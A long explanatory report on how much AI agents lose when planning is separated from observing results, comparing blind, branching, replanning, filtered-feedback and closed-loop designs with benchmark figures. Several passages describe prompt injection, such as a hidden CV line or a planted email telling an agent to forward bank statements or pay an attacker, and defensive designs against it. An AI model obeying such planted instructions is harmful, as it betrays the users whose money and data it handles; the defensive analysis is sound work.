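# What AI agents lose when planning is cut off from the results of their actions

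## What it means to plan with and without feedback

An AI agent is a large language model that carries out a task by calling tools, which are functions that search a mailbox, run a command, click on a screen or send money. At a conference in May 2025, Hannah Moran of Anthropic defined agents as "models using tools in a loop" (Willison, 2025). In most agents, the model picks one tool call and reads the result before picking the next. Some developers deliberately break that loop by having the model write its plan before it sees any results, because a plan fixed in advance can cost less, a person can check it, and a hostile web page cannot change it. This report examines how much worse agents perform their tasks as a result.

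The environment is whatever the tools act on, such as a mailbox, a bank's website or a file system. An action is one tool call, and an observation is what the environment returns after it, such as a list of search results, an error message or a screenshot. The history is the record of past actions and observations. As *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) defines it, an ordinary agent bases each new action on that history. The planner decides which actions to take, and the executor carries them out. The executor may be a plain program, a second model or a combination of the two. The division matters mainly when the planner and executor receive different information. Saying that the planner "sees" something means only that it enters the planning model's input.

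### Five ways to pay an invoice

Suppose a user asks an agent to find the plumber's invoice in their mailbox and pay it. The agent has tools to search mail, open attachments and make bank transfers.

With a blind plan, the planner receives only that sentence and a description of the tools. It writes a fixed list of steps: search for "plumber invoice", open the attachment of the first result, transfer the amount shown to the account shown. The executor can pass values from one step to the next, such as the amount from the attachment to the transfer, but nothing in the mailbox can change which steps run. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case, in which an assistant has to send today's schedule to the user's boss. Its plan has two calls, one to read the calendar and one to write to a fixed address,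 with a blank where the message will go. In the invoice example, suppose that the plumber sent a reminder after the invoice, so the first search result has no attachment. The blind plan fails at the second step and can't be revised.

Some open-loop planners see the starting state. The robot planner in *Using Language Models as Closed-Loop High-Level Planners for Robotics Applications* (2025) receives the current state of the scene before it writes its full sequence of actions. It is still open loop because it writes that sequence without seeing the result of any of its actions.

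A branching plan can allow for the reminder. The planner has the same information as the blind planner, at the same moment, but it writes a program with conditions, such as "if the first result has no attachment, try the next one" or "if nothing mentions a plumber, search for 'plumbing'". Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, built such a design for agents that operate a desktop through screenshots and clicks. Their planner cannot see the screen. While its program runs, a second model looks at the screen and supplies descriptions or coordinates, and a function checks the description against a condition the planner predicted, such as "a cookie banner is visible". An ordinary interpreter then takes the matching branch, and none of these answers go back to the planner.

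A branching plan does react to the world while it runs. The plans of Foerster and colleagues averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, and roughly half the steps were fallbacks that a given run never used. But the planner can't think again after an observation, because every response has to be in the program before it starts. One of their test tasks asks for the natural products database on drugs.com. The site's own search returns no link with that name, and the database is listed under one of the categories reached through "drugs & medications". An agent that can look around the site has a fair chance of finding it, but a planner that must write the route beforehand has to guess it or include enough general searching in the plan to find it by chance.

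Some designs that use plain language instead of code have the same requirement. The planner's instructions in *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (2026) require a "decision-complete" plan that leaves the executor no judgment calls and covers both outcomes of any step that could succeed or fail.

With replanning, the planner sees results during execution, though not after every action. For the invoice, it might plan as far as opening the attachment, see the result, and then plan the payment. *AdaPlanner* (Sun, Zhuang and colleagues, 2023) puts a check at the end of each sub-goal, for instance that an agent in a simulated kitchen is now holding the lettuce. The plan continues as long as the checks pass. When one fails, the planner receives a short report with the agent's location, what it is holding and its last three exchanges with the environment. It rewrites the plan, and execution resumes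 partway through. Agents can also replan without a failure. The cautious agents in *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (2026) plan only as far as established facts allow, for instance up to entering an unexplored room, and extend the plan once that segment has succeeded.

The fourth design, filtered feedback, exists because of prompt injection. In prompt injection, someone plants instructions in content that an agent reads, such as an email, a web page or a file, to change what the agent does. This works because a language model takes in the user's request and the planted text as one stream, with no enforced boundary between instructions and data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve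 it for interview. He thinks the weakness may never go away entirely, and advises developers to use safeguards that don't depend on the model to limit what the system can do.

The planted text in the mailbox might be an email telling the agent to forward the user's bank statements to a stranger. A closed-loop planner reads that email, whereas the email cannot add a step to a plan finished before anyone opened the mailbox. It can still corrupt a value inside a step. If the agent mistakes the attacker's message for the plumber's, it will make the planned transfer to the wrong account. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge the equivalent risk in their calendar example.

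Filtered feedback lets the planner see the screen at every step but hides the parts an attacker could have written. In *Secure-CUA* (Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2026), labelled placeholders cover all untrusted regions of the screen. For the invoice, the planner would see the mail program's buttons and menus, but blank boxes in place of the senders, subjects and messages. It then writes a small program for the next action only, which uses an isolated model to check whether the third box holds a plumber's invoice and, if so, clicks on it. The planner never sees the model's answer, but it does see the next screen, again with the boxes blank, and can plan again from there. Other versions let simple values through to the planner. A masking system used as a baseline in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) restricts the isolated model's answers to true or false, numbers,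 dates and choices from a fixed list, which leave little room for an instruction.

In a full closed loop, the planner sees each result, unfiltered, before it chooses its next action. In OpenAI's coding agent, for example, the model requests a tool call, the software runs it and appends the output to the prompt, and the model reads the longer prompt before requesting anything else (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*). ReAct, which *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) credits with pioneering this use of feedback, interleaves written reasoning with actions. Desktop agents tend to keep a shorter record because screenshots are bulky. The ordinary agent in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* gets the current screenshot and the last ten observations, along with its own responses and actions. Given the plumber's reminder, such an agent can notice the missing attachment,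 scroll down to the original, and stop to ask about a total that looks too high, even if nobody anticipated any of this.

An agent can have a plan without being open loop. Codex has a tool for updating its plan as it works, and the agent in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) follows a pre-written list of steps but is instructed to adapt them to the current screen. The survey *OS Agents* (2025) similarly distinguishes "global" planning, which happens once, from "iterative" planning, which continues as the environment changes.

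### Measuring what the planner loses

The penalty is the drop in task success when feedback is removed. Ideally, an experimenter would measure it by running the same model on the same tasks with and without feedback. Few comparisons isolate feedback this way. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that a test of an agent scores the model and the surrounding software together, and removing feedback usually means new software and often a second model. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) reports a separated design that beat a ReAct agent by 8.6 percentage points on the same 361 desktop tasks, with up to five attempts each. But the ReAct agent was a small model working alone, while the separated design used GPT-5 as its planner. When a larger model replaced the small one, the advantage fell to 2.5 points. This negative penalty is probably due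 more to GPT-5 than to the removal of feedback.

The same results can also support different conclusions. Choudhary and colleagues tested three designs on 400 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark of working websites, using three model configurations and five runs per task. The token figures below are averages over the twelve combinations of website and model. Tokens are the word fragments by which providers bill. The last column divides tokens per attempt by the success rate.

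| Design | Tasks solved | Penalty, points | Penalty, share of closed-loop score | Tokens per attempt | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed loop | 55.12% | – | – | 375,000 | 680,000 |
| Filtered feedback | 53.55% | 1.57 | 3% | 414,000 | 773,000 |
| Branching plan | 13.17% | 41.95 | 76% | 182,000 | 1,380,000 |

The branching plan uses less than half as many tokens per attempt as the closed loop, but twice as many per solved task. These figures exclude the work of finding and fixing failures, which is considerable for bank transfers. GPT-5 wrote the branching plans in every configuration, while newer models ran the other two designs, so some of the 42-point difference may be due to the older planner.

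The same drop in percentage points is a larger share of an agent's successes when its closed-loop score is lower. An agent that drops from 90% to 80% loses a ninth of its successes, while one that drops from 20% to 10% loses half. The drop in points gives the number of extra failures to expect per 100 tasks. The share lost is more useful for comparing benchmarks of unequal difficulty, though when the closed-loop score is very low, the results of a few tasks can change it a lot.

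Small penalties warrant caution in either unit. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a 6-point gap on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, between the most and least generous allotments of computing resources. A penalty of a point or two between runs on different machines could therefore come entirely from the difference in machines.

An agent's score also depends on how many attempts it gets. Pass@k is the share of tasks solved by at least one of k independent attempts, and it rises with k even if the agent gets no better. An agent with a 30% chance of solving each task on every attempt has a pass@1 of 30% and a pass@5 of 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. Foerster and colleagues call the measure an upper bound because it assumes that something can pick out the successful attempt. It suits invoice payments poorly, since an agent that pays the wrong account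 four times and the right one once still passes. Anthropic also describes a stricter measure, the chance that all k attempts succeed, which is about 42% over three attempts for an agent that succeeds 75% of the time.

Foerster and colleagues report that their branching plans retain up to 57% of the performance of frontier models, but this figure compares five attempts with one. It comes from 109 desktop tasks that a closed-loop agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved in a single attempt. The branching plans solved 62 of them within five attempts, and 31 (28.4%) on the first. The 28.4% probably understates the share retained with equal attempts, because the closed-loop agent presumably solved some of the 109 tasks by luck and would not solve them all again, and because the figure excludes any tasks that only the branching plans could solve. The experiment does not show how much higher the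 share would be. The 109 tasks are also likely to be short ones, which are easier to plan in advance, because the closed-loop agent was limited to 15 steps. Under that limit it solved 37.7% of the full benchmark, against a published 58.1% with 50 steps.

Those who build agents disagree about whether these losses are acceptable. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* calls it crucial for agents to get "ground truth" from the environment at each step, and recommends agents for problems where nobody can fix the path beforehand. Others think the benefits of separating planning from feedback justify the losses. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable safety guarantees, and prefer agents that do less but that planted text cannot redirect. Writing the plan in advance also lets a person read and approve it before it runs.

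The third view is that feedback is overrated. Foerster and colleagues found that three very different screen-reading models using the same planning method scored within 3.3 points of one another, while the choice of planner made a large difference. They conclude that current benchmarks "rely less on real-time reactivity than previously thought". If they are right, much of the measured penalty for planning without feedback comes from weak planners and badly written plans, and it should shrink as models get better at reasoning ahead.

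## The case for deciding each step after seeing the last result

Supporters of closed loops point out that a planner can't deduce everything it needs. An agent can't work out by reasoning alone whether a hotel has a free room on Friday. Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking vs. Doing*, argue that every extra step in an environment can bring in new information, whereas "thinking for longer simply reorganizes information that the agent already has". An agent that reasons at length about one hotel may miss a better one that it would have found by opening more listings.

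Mistakes also add up when an agent doesn't check its results. Suppose each step of a 20-step task succeeds 95% of the time, and one failed step ruins the task. An agent that never checks its results completes 0.95²⁰, or 36%, of its tasks. If it notices every failure and retries once, each step succeeds 99.75% of the time and it completes 95% of its tasks. This assumes that failures are independent, easy to recognise and harmless enough to allow a second try. A branching plan can also include retries for the failures its author expected, so this is mostly an argument against plans that ignore results entirely.

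There is also an economic argument that systems able to act and observe for themselves will displace systems that only give advice. It is older than today's agents and is based on different evidence, so the experiments come first.

### How ReAct works

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced the pattern that most later agents follow. Before step t, the model's input is the context c_t = (o_1, a_1, …, a_{t−1}, o_t), the history of observations and actions so far. An agent without ReAct maps that context straight to its next action. ReAct also lets the model write a "thought", which is free text that doesn't affect the environment or return an observation. The software adds the thought to the context, where it can influence later choices.

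For question answering, the loop runs as follows:

1. The model reads the context and writes a thought.
2. It writes an action, such as a search.
3. The software carries out the action and appends the observation to the context.
4. The loop repeats until the model issues a "finish" action with its answer or reaches the step limit.

In tasks with many actions, such as household games, the model decides when to write a thought. Instead of training a model for their main experiments, Yao and colleagues gave PaLM-540B, a Google language model, a handful of worked examples written by people.

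In one of their demonstrations, the model has to find which device, other than the Apple Remote, can control the program that Apple first built the remote for. It searches for the Apple Remote and learns that the program was Front Row. It then searches for "Front Row", but Wikipedia has no page with that exact title, so the tool returns a list of similar titles. The model writes that it should try "Front Row (software)", searches again, and finds that the keyboard's function keys also work. When the same model has to answer from memory, it names the iPhone, iPad and iPod Touch.

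A blind plan could have passed the program's name from the first search to the second, but it would have stopped at the missing page. A branching plan would have needed a rule for choosing among similar titles. The ReAct agent didn't need such a rule, because the model chose a title after the search returned the list.

### What the ReAct experiments removed

Yao and colleagues compared ReAct with one version that acts without writing thoughts and another that reasons without acting. HotpotQA consists of questions that require facts from at least two Wikipedia passages. In FEVER, the task is to decide whether Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it, or lacks the information to decide. ALFWorld is a text game in which the agent does chores in a simulated house, such as finding a pepper shaker and putting it in a drawer. The ALFWorld scores below are for the best of six prompts on 134 games.

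| Version | Writes reasoning | Receives observations | HotpotQA | FEVER | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | Yes | Yes | 27.4% | 60.9% | 71% |
| Acting only | No | Yes | 25.7% | 58.9% | 45% |
| Reasoning only | Yes | No | 29.4% | 56.3% | Not run |

The ALFWorld result, the most impressive of these, doesn't measure what an agent loses by planning without seeing results. Both agents saw every observation, so the 26-point gap shows what the model gained from writing down its reasoning. The same is true of WebShop, a simulated online shop, where ReAct bought a fully suitable product in 40% of cases and the acting-only agent in 30%. Yao and colleagues also tested an ALFWorld agent whose thoughts were restricted to the state of the environment and what remained to be done, and it scored 53%, again with all its observations. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic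 Large Language Models* (2024) disputes even the gain from reasoning, attributing ReAct's performance to worked examples that closely resemble the test tasks.

Only the reasoning-only version removed observations. It scored 4.6 points (8%) lower than ReAct on FEVER but 2 points higher on HotpotQA. Neither figure isolates the effect of removing observations, because the reasoning-only model also lost the ability to search Wikipedia. An open-loop agent would still run its planned searches, and a second model could write the answer from the results.

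The failures help explain the mixed result. Yao and colleagues examined 200 HotpotQA attempts by hand, half of them successful. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the reasoning-only model's failures and none of ReAct's. They also appeared in 14% of the reasoning-only model's correct answers, compared with 6% of ReAct's. But ReAct's search tool returned only the first five sentences of a page, and unhelpful search results caused 23% of its failures. Another 47% were reasoning errors, including cases where the model kept repeating the same thought and action.

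The best scores came from combining the model's memory with search. In one combination, the model sampled 21 answers from memory and switched to ReAct if fewer than half of them agreed, which raised the FEVER score to 64.6%. The reverse arrangement, in which the model fell back on memory when ReAct ran out of steps, reached 35.1% on HotpotQA. Search presumably helps most when the model can't answer from memory. A large model can answer many questions about Wikipedia that way, but not questions about the contents of a user's mailbox.

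### Robots with and without feedback

*Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022), a robotics paper from a few months earlier, provided a clearer test. It had a language model choose from skills that a robot already had, such as picking up a named object, and varied the feedback the model received about the results. "Success" feedback indicated whether the last skill had worked, and "object" feedback described what was on the table or in the room.

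In one experiment, a robot arm had to finish a stack of three blocks or sort food and condiments onto separate plates. The open-loop version received a list of visible objects once, at the start. The closed-loop version received a new list and a success report after every step. Over ten runs of each task, the open-loop robot succeeded 20% of the time and the closed-loop robot 90%. With only one kind of feedback, it succeeded 40% to 45% of the time. Without updated object lists, the planner left out objects that had been hidden at the start, and without success reports, it didn't retry when the arm missed.

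Twenty runs are enough to establish a gap that wide, but its size depends a lot on the set-up. The arm was normally reliable, so Huang and colleagues added random errors to its movements to create failures the planner could recover from. Few software tools fail at random like this. A request to open a named file generally opens that file, so an agent loses less by not checking the result.

The second robot worked in an office kitchen. Its baseline was SayCan, an earlier system that combines the language model's ratings of each skill with separate estimates of whether that skill is likely to work. These estimates affect which skill the robot chooses, but the language model never receives them, so SayCan is a separated design, though not a strictly open-loop one. Across 120 trials, SayCan succeeded 30.8% of the time, compared with 60.4% when the model received success and object feedback. That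 is 29.6 points lower, a relative drop of 49%.

Feedback made less difference when nobody interfered with the robot. SayCan completed 50% of the object-handling tasks, and the version with full feedback completed 75%. On drawer tasks, they scored 83% and 100%. When people deliberately made the robot's skills fail, SayCan fell to 12.5% on object handling and zero on everything else, while the full-feedback version scored between 33% and 75%. People supplied the object feedback in the kitchen, so the robot may have had better information than its own cameras would have given it.

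Huang and colleagues ran a larger set of simulated tests, with 50 attempts at each of eight block-moving tasks. Every version of the planner received object feedback, so the tests compared less feedback with more. Adding success reports raised the average score across the eight tasks from 38% to 43%. Adding descriptions of progress towards the goal instead raised it to 51%, but that planner was also prompted to reason step by step, so the gain can't be attributed to feedback alone. More feedback didn't always help, since success reports lowered the score from 52% to 46% on the task of putting all the blocks in one bowl.

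Some of the most persuasive evidence is anecdotal. The planner, asked to put two blocks in a purple bowl, told the robot to pick up a purple block that the researchers had made too heavy to lift. After the attempt failed and the planner received a hint about the weight, it proposed finding a lighter block, and the robot completed the task. A plan written beforehand could have allowed for a heavy block only if its writer had thought of that possibility. However, the planner sometimes ignored its feedback and asked for objects that weren't there.

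### Correcting a step or revising the plan

A planner that sees a bad result can change its next action or reconsider the whole plan. In *AdaPlanner*, Sun and colleagues divide agents into three kinds. An open-loop agent makes a plan P_0 from the goal and the first observation and keeps to it. A step-correcting agent chooses each action using the goal, the context and P_0, but leaves the rest of the plan unchanged. A plan-revising agent uses the goal, the context and the previous plan P_{t−1} to produce a new plan P_t. They count ReAct and Inner Monologue as step-correcting, and argue that such agents can make a choice that suits the moment but harms the task later.

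With the same GPT-3 model, AdaPlanner solved 91.8% of the 134 ALFWorld games and ReAct solved 61.9%. With GPT-3.5, they solved 80.6% and 47.8%. Sun and colleagues did not test an open-loop agent or remove observations or reasoning in this comparison. They compared two ways of using feedback, and AdaPlanner did better while consulting its planner less often.

Much of that advantage seems to come from writing plans as code. When Sun and colleagues had AdaPlanner write its plans in ordinary language instead, its ALFWorld score with GPT-3.5 fell from 81% to 46%, slightly below ReAct's. The code plans contain loops and conditions, such as an instruction to visit each likely location until the lettuce turns up, so they branch even before any revision. The experiment doesn't show how many games AdaPlanner would have won with unrevised code plans, though Sun and colleagues report that success rose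 with each further round of revision.

On MiniWoB++, a set of small web tasks, AdaPlanner scored 91.1% on nine tasks where the page changes after an action, compared with 81.6% for a step-correcting agent. On 44 tasks without such feedback, the two scored almost the same, at 93.2% and 92.7%, presumably because AdaPlanner saw nothing that would lead it to revise its plan.

Yuchen Zhuang, who had worked on AdaPlanner, later led a study that did include all three types, *ToolChain* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2023). It tested them on home searches, trip bookings, spreadsheets and simulated housework, all through calls to software functions. The scores are averages over the four areas.

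| Agent | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Open loop | 59.2% | 70.0% |
| ReAct (step-correcting) | 59.3% | 69.6% |
| AdaPlanner (plan-revising) | 63.5% | 72.1% |

The open-loop agent lost essentially nothing compared with ReAct. It scored 4.3 points lower than AdaPlanner with GPT-3.5 and 2.1 points lower with GPT-4, or 7% and 3% of AdaPlanner's score. Zhuang and colleagues explain that AdaPlanner depends heavily on feedback from the environment, which isn't always available when agents use tools. This seriously limits the case for closed loops. When a robot drops a block, it observes something that calls for a different action, but a booking function that accepts a correct request may return nothing that would change the plan.

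### The old benchmarks today

Newer models do much better on ALFWorld. Zhou, Tie and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios*, ran eight models as ReAct agents on 55 tasks from each of several benchmarks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 94.5% of the ALFWorld tasks, compared with PaLM's 71% in 2022. It failed only three tasks, and the models in the study are now several generations old, so ALFWorld is no longer much use for comparing closed-loop agents.

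HotpotQA scores have risen less. The best ReAct agent in the same study, which used DeepSeek-R1, scored 43.6%. Part of the remaining gap may come from marking that requires an exact match. Among the ReAct failures that Yao and colleagues examined in 2022, 29% were correct answers that didn't match the expected wording.

Zhou and colleagues also tested the models on PlanBench, where a model has to write valid plans for formal puzzles. GPT-4o did this 20% of the time but solved 89% of the ALFWorld tasks. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, scored 94% on PlanBench and 84% on ALFWorld. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but GPT-4o's results fit the closed-loop argument well. A model that is poor at writing complete plans can still do a long chore if it gets the result of each step. Every agent in the ALFWorld test received feedback, so these results do not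 measure how well the newer models would do the chores without it.

### Acting more or thinking longer

If missing information holds agents back, they should gain more from extra steps than from extra thought. Shen and colleagues tested this on WebArena with Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google. The model solved 23.8% of 62 tasks when it reasoned briefly before each action. They then tried three ways of using more computing power. The first prompted the agent to check its work whenever it declared the task finished, which often led it to take further actions. The second made it think longer before each action. The third sampled several actions at each step and took the most common one.

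Checking raised success to at least 28%, while using the same number of tokens on the other methods raised it by less than 3 points. When told to check, the agent changed its decision about a quarter of the time. In one case, checking showed that it had found the right address but hadn't made the change the task required. When told to think longer, the agent changed its action 15% of the time, mostly by reordering sub-tasks.

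The result favours acting by only 2 points, or about one task out of 62. The checking prompt also makes the model think again, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of new observations. Repeated checks could also do harm. Success fell on map tasks, where the agent sometimes reconsidered correct answers and rejected them.

Shen and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completed tasks, to teach the agent when to keep going. On WebVoyager, a test on live websites, the untrained agent scored 55.8%. Training with a limit of 10 steps raised the score to 59.1%, but training with a limit of 30 lowered it to 45.2% because the agent explored aimlessly. Raising the limit from 10 to 30 during training produced a score of 64.8%. As that agent learned to take more steps, it wrote less reasoning at each one.

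In one example, the agent had to find the baking temperature for an apple pie recipe with at least four stars and 50 reviews. A pop-up that it couldn't close blocked the first recipe, and the second gave no temperature. The agent went back to the list and found one that met every condition. On some sites, however, the extra exploration hurt. The agent scored 45.2% on GitHub tasks, against 70.9% for the agent trained with the 10-step limit. Shen and colleagues found that it sometimes searched the wider web instead of using a site's own filters, and picked up distracting information there.

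*The Danger of Overthinking* (Cuadron, Li and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion about coding agents. The study analysed about 4,000 attempts by 19 models to fix real software faults from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. A separate model scored each attempt from 0 to 10 for "overthinking", meaning relying on internal reasoning instead of seeking or using feedback. The scoring model looked for agents that kept planning without acting, gave up because of their own predictions, or issued several dependent actions at once, in effect following a short blind plan when they could have waited for each result.

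Models with higher overthinking scores fixed fewer faults. Each extra point on the overthinking score was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower among models trained to reason at length, and about 16 percentage points lower among the others. The judge didn't know which fixes had worked, and its scores agreed well with those of four human experts on a sample of 20 attempts. This is still a correlation, so overthinking may not have caused the failures. Smaller models tended to overthink more, and they would probably have fixed fewer faults anyway. An agent may also start speculating because it is already stuck.

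"Overthinking" is a slightly misleading name. OpenAI's o1 had a lower overthinking score at its high reasoning setting than at its low one, 2.43 against 2.77, so it made better use of its environment when it reasoned more. The high setting fixed 29.1% of the faults for $1,400, and the low setting fixed 21.0% for $400. When Cuadron and colleagues ran the low setting twice and kept the attempt with the lower overthinking score, they fixed 27.3% of the faults for $800.

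In both studies, every agent saw the results of its actions, so neither study measures what agents lose without them. They support the narrower claim that agents with access to feedback do better when they use it well. Cuadron and colleagues go further, arguing that an agent that neglects feedback remains "constrained by the limitations of its partial or inaccurate world model" however much computing power it has. That is probably true of facts the model cannot infer. It is less clear for a familiar website or a standard software library, where a stronger model may be able to predict the next result.

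### The economic argument

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, responds to a proposal to make advanced AI safer by building only "tool AIs", which answer questions and leave humans to approve and carry out any action. Google Maps is the standard example, since it suggests a route but doesn't drive the car. Gwern argues that competition would undermine this arrangement, because customers want to reach their destination and directions are only a substitute for being driven there.

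Part of the argument is about speed. If a person accounts for half the time a trading firm takes to make each decision, even infinitely fast software can only double the firm's pace. As the software improves, the person causes a larger share of the delay, and the firm gains more by removing them. Gwern cites a form of chess in which people played with computer assistance. The human partners at first chose most of the moves, later picked from the computer's suggestions, and by about 2007 were increasingly losing games through their own mistakes. Law and the fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, Gwern writes, "but the pressure will always be there". More recently, *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, likewise says that current AI companies are trying to make their systems more agentic because it makes business sense.

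Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent because they can choose what to learn next. Suppose a learner has to locate a threshold between 0 and 1 to within 0.01. It needs on the order of 100 examples if they are chosen randomly. If it can pick each example after seeing the answer to the last, it can halve the remaining range every time and finish in about seven. Statisticians see similar gains when they use a trial's early results to decide how long to run it.

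Separated designs don't need a person at every step, so they are not tool AIs in this sense, and Gwern's argument about human delay barely applies to them except where someone has to approve the plan. Gwern also argues that an agent can always do at least as well as a tool, because it can choose not to act, and can do better whenever acting helps. This argument applies directly to separated designs. A closed-loop planner could ignore every observation and follow a fixed plan, so in principle it should never do worse than an open-loop one.

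Gwern adds that the agent must be able to learn when acting doesn't help. Current agents often fail to meet the equivalent condition for observations, which is being able to learn when observing doesn't help. Extra browsing distracted Shen and colleagues' agent on GitHub, and ReAct did marginally worse than an open-loop GPT-4 in Zhuang and colleagues' tests. Prompt injection is the extreme case. A planner that could reliably ignore planted instructions would lose nothing by reading them, and developers would have much less reason to hide observations from it.

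The economic argument also depends on what customers count as performance. Gwern expects customers to prefer agents over tools "unless they're considerably worse". An agent that completes more payments but occasionally sends one to a thief may well be considerably worse for a bank, even if it scores highest on every benchmark of task success.

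## The case for writing the whole plan first

Cost, security and oversight are the three reasons for writing the whole plan in advance, and they don't justify the same losses. A plan that saves tokens but often fails may save nothing, because someone has to deal with the failures. But a bank that wants security might accept many failed payments to prevent one theft.

### Fewer calls to the model

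Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023) argued in *ReWOO* that writing the whole plan first is cheaper because the agent sends fewer tokens. Commercial language models keep no memory between calls, so a ReAct agent must resend its instructions, worked examples and entire history for every action. Suppose the instructions, examples and question come to c tokens, and each step adds s tokens of reasoning, action and observation. Over k steps the agent sends kc + sk(k − 1)/2 tokens, and the second term grows with the square of the number of steps. ReWOO calls the main model only twice, once to plan and once to answer, and sends roughly 2c + ks. If c is 1,000 and s is 200, a five-step task takes 7,000 input tokens with ReAct and 3,000 with ReWOO. A ten-step task takes 19,000 with ReAct and 4,000 with ReWOO. Providers have since begun to charge less for text that their models have recently processed, so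 the saving in money is now smaller than the saving in tokens.

ReWOO, short for "reasoning without observation", has three parts. A planner writes a plan containing all the tool calls before any are made, with placeholders such as #E1 for their results. A worker makes the calls and fills in the placeholders. A solver reads the plan and the results and writes the answer, but it can't request more tool calls.

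One HotpotQA question asks who made the 1989 comic book whose film version featured the actor Jon Polito. The planner wrote four steps:

1. Search Wikipedia for "Jon Raymond Polito" and store the result as #E1.
2. Ask a language model for the name of the 1989 comic book, given #E1, and store the answer as #E2.
3. Search Wikipedia for "#E2 film version" and store the result as #E3.
4. Ask a language model who made #E2, given #E3.

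The planner could write the plan without knowing which film it was looking for. The first search returned an article that mentions several of Polito's films, the model in step 2 picked *The Rocketeer*, and the remaining steps led to its creator, Dave Stevens. A ReAct agent reached the same answer through much the same steps.

Both were wrong. Polito's article also mentions *The Crow*, the film based on a 1989 comic book by James O'Barr. The article on *The Rocketeer* mentions that Stevens sold the film rights in 1983. The ReAct agent had that sentence and could have used it to search again, but it didn't, so the feedback was no help on this question.

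Xu and colleagues compared the two designs using GPT-3.5 with the same tools, and had GPT-4 judge the answers. They also tested GPT-3.5 without tools, both answering directly and reasoning first, and the table gives the better of those two scores.

| Benchmark | ReAct | ReWOO | Best without tools | ReAct tokens | ReWOO tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 40.8% | 42.4% | 41.6% | 9,795 | 1,986 |
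| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 59.4% | 66.6% | 80.6% | 4,213 | 1,341 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 62.0% | 62.4% | 67.4% | 1,874 | 1,089 |
| StrategyQA (yes-or-no puzzles) | 64.6% | 66.6% | 64.6% | 1,686 | 1,287 |
| Physics questions | 64.1% | 66.0% | 62.2% | 2,163 | 1,226 |
| Sports statements | 58.6% | 61.3% | 68.0% | 1,720 | 854 |
| 2023 State of the Union address | 64.8% | 70.2% | 60.8% | 1,840 | 1,049 |

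ReWOO, which writes the whole plan before seeing any results, scored higher than ReAct on all seven benchmarks. On HotpotQA, it also used about a fifth as many tokens. Because its accuracy did not drop, its proportional saving was just as large per correct answer, which was not true of the branching plans in Choudhary and colleagues' web tests.

Most of the differences in accuracy are small, though, and the one on HotpotQA reverses if answers have to match the expected wording exactly, with ReAct at 32.2% and ReWOO at 30.4%. On three benchmarks the model did better with no tools than with either design, so those benchmarks can't show much about the value of seeing search results. The State of the Union questions are a better test because Xu and colleagues wrote them to require recent facts. Tools helped there, and ReWOO still led ReAct by 5.4 points.

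To find out why, Xu and colleagues read 100 HotpotQA failures from each design. They found bad reasoning in 76 of ReAct's and 51 of ReWOO's. ReAct agents also commonly alternated between two tools until they reached the context limit. Eighteen of ReAct's failures exceeded GPT-3.5's limit of 4,096 tokens, while none of ReWOO's did. Current models accept far longer inputs, so this part of ReWOO's advantage has mostly disappeared.

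Tools that returned nothing useful caused more failures for ReWOO, 29 cases against 20. In one kind of failure, the plan relied on a model extracting a person's age from their Wikipedia article. The article didn't give the age, and no later step could look elsewhere.

Xu and colleagues also made every tool return "No evidence found". ReAct's accuracy fell from 40.8% to zero, and ReWOO's from 42.4% to 13.2%. ReWOO probably lost less accuracy because its solver has to give an answer whatever the tools return, and can draw on the model's memory. In one TriviaQA example, the search for the singer Melanie C found no page, but the next step still correctly named her collaborator Lisa Lopes. Filling in missing results from memory would be risky in an agent that pays invoices.

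Xu and colleagues themselves point out the method's clearest limit. In one ALFWorld task, the agent has to put a vase in a safe, in a room with 12 shelves, five drawers and four cabinets. The planner doesn't know where the vase is, so its plan has to include a visit to every place the vase might be. A ReAct agent can stop searching once it finds a vase, so the full plan always has as many steps as the ReAct agent would take in its worst case.

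Kim, Moon and colleagues (2023), in *An LLM Compiler for Parallel Function Calling*, used advance planning to save time as well. To work out how much Microsoft's market value must rise to exceed Apple's, their planner writes two searches and a calculation with placeholders for both results. Neither search depends on the other, so the software runs them at the same time. On HotpotQA questions that compare two things, their system scored 62.0%, while ReAct scored 62.5% with added instructions to stop it from repeating searches or finishing too early. Their system was 1.8 times as fast as ReAct and cost less than a third as much. On a film recommendation test, it was 3.7 times as fast, cost about 15% as much, and was 4.7 points more accurate.

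Kim and colleagues fixed the plan in advance for some tasks, but in the Game of 24, where a player combines four numbers to make 24, they let the planner replan after every round. Their system tries several partial solutions in each round and keeps the best. Because the second round depends on which ones were kept from the first, the planner can't write it in advance.

### Protection from planted text

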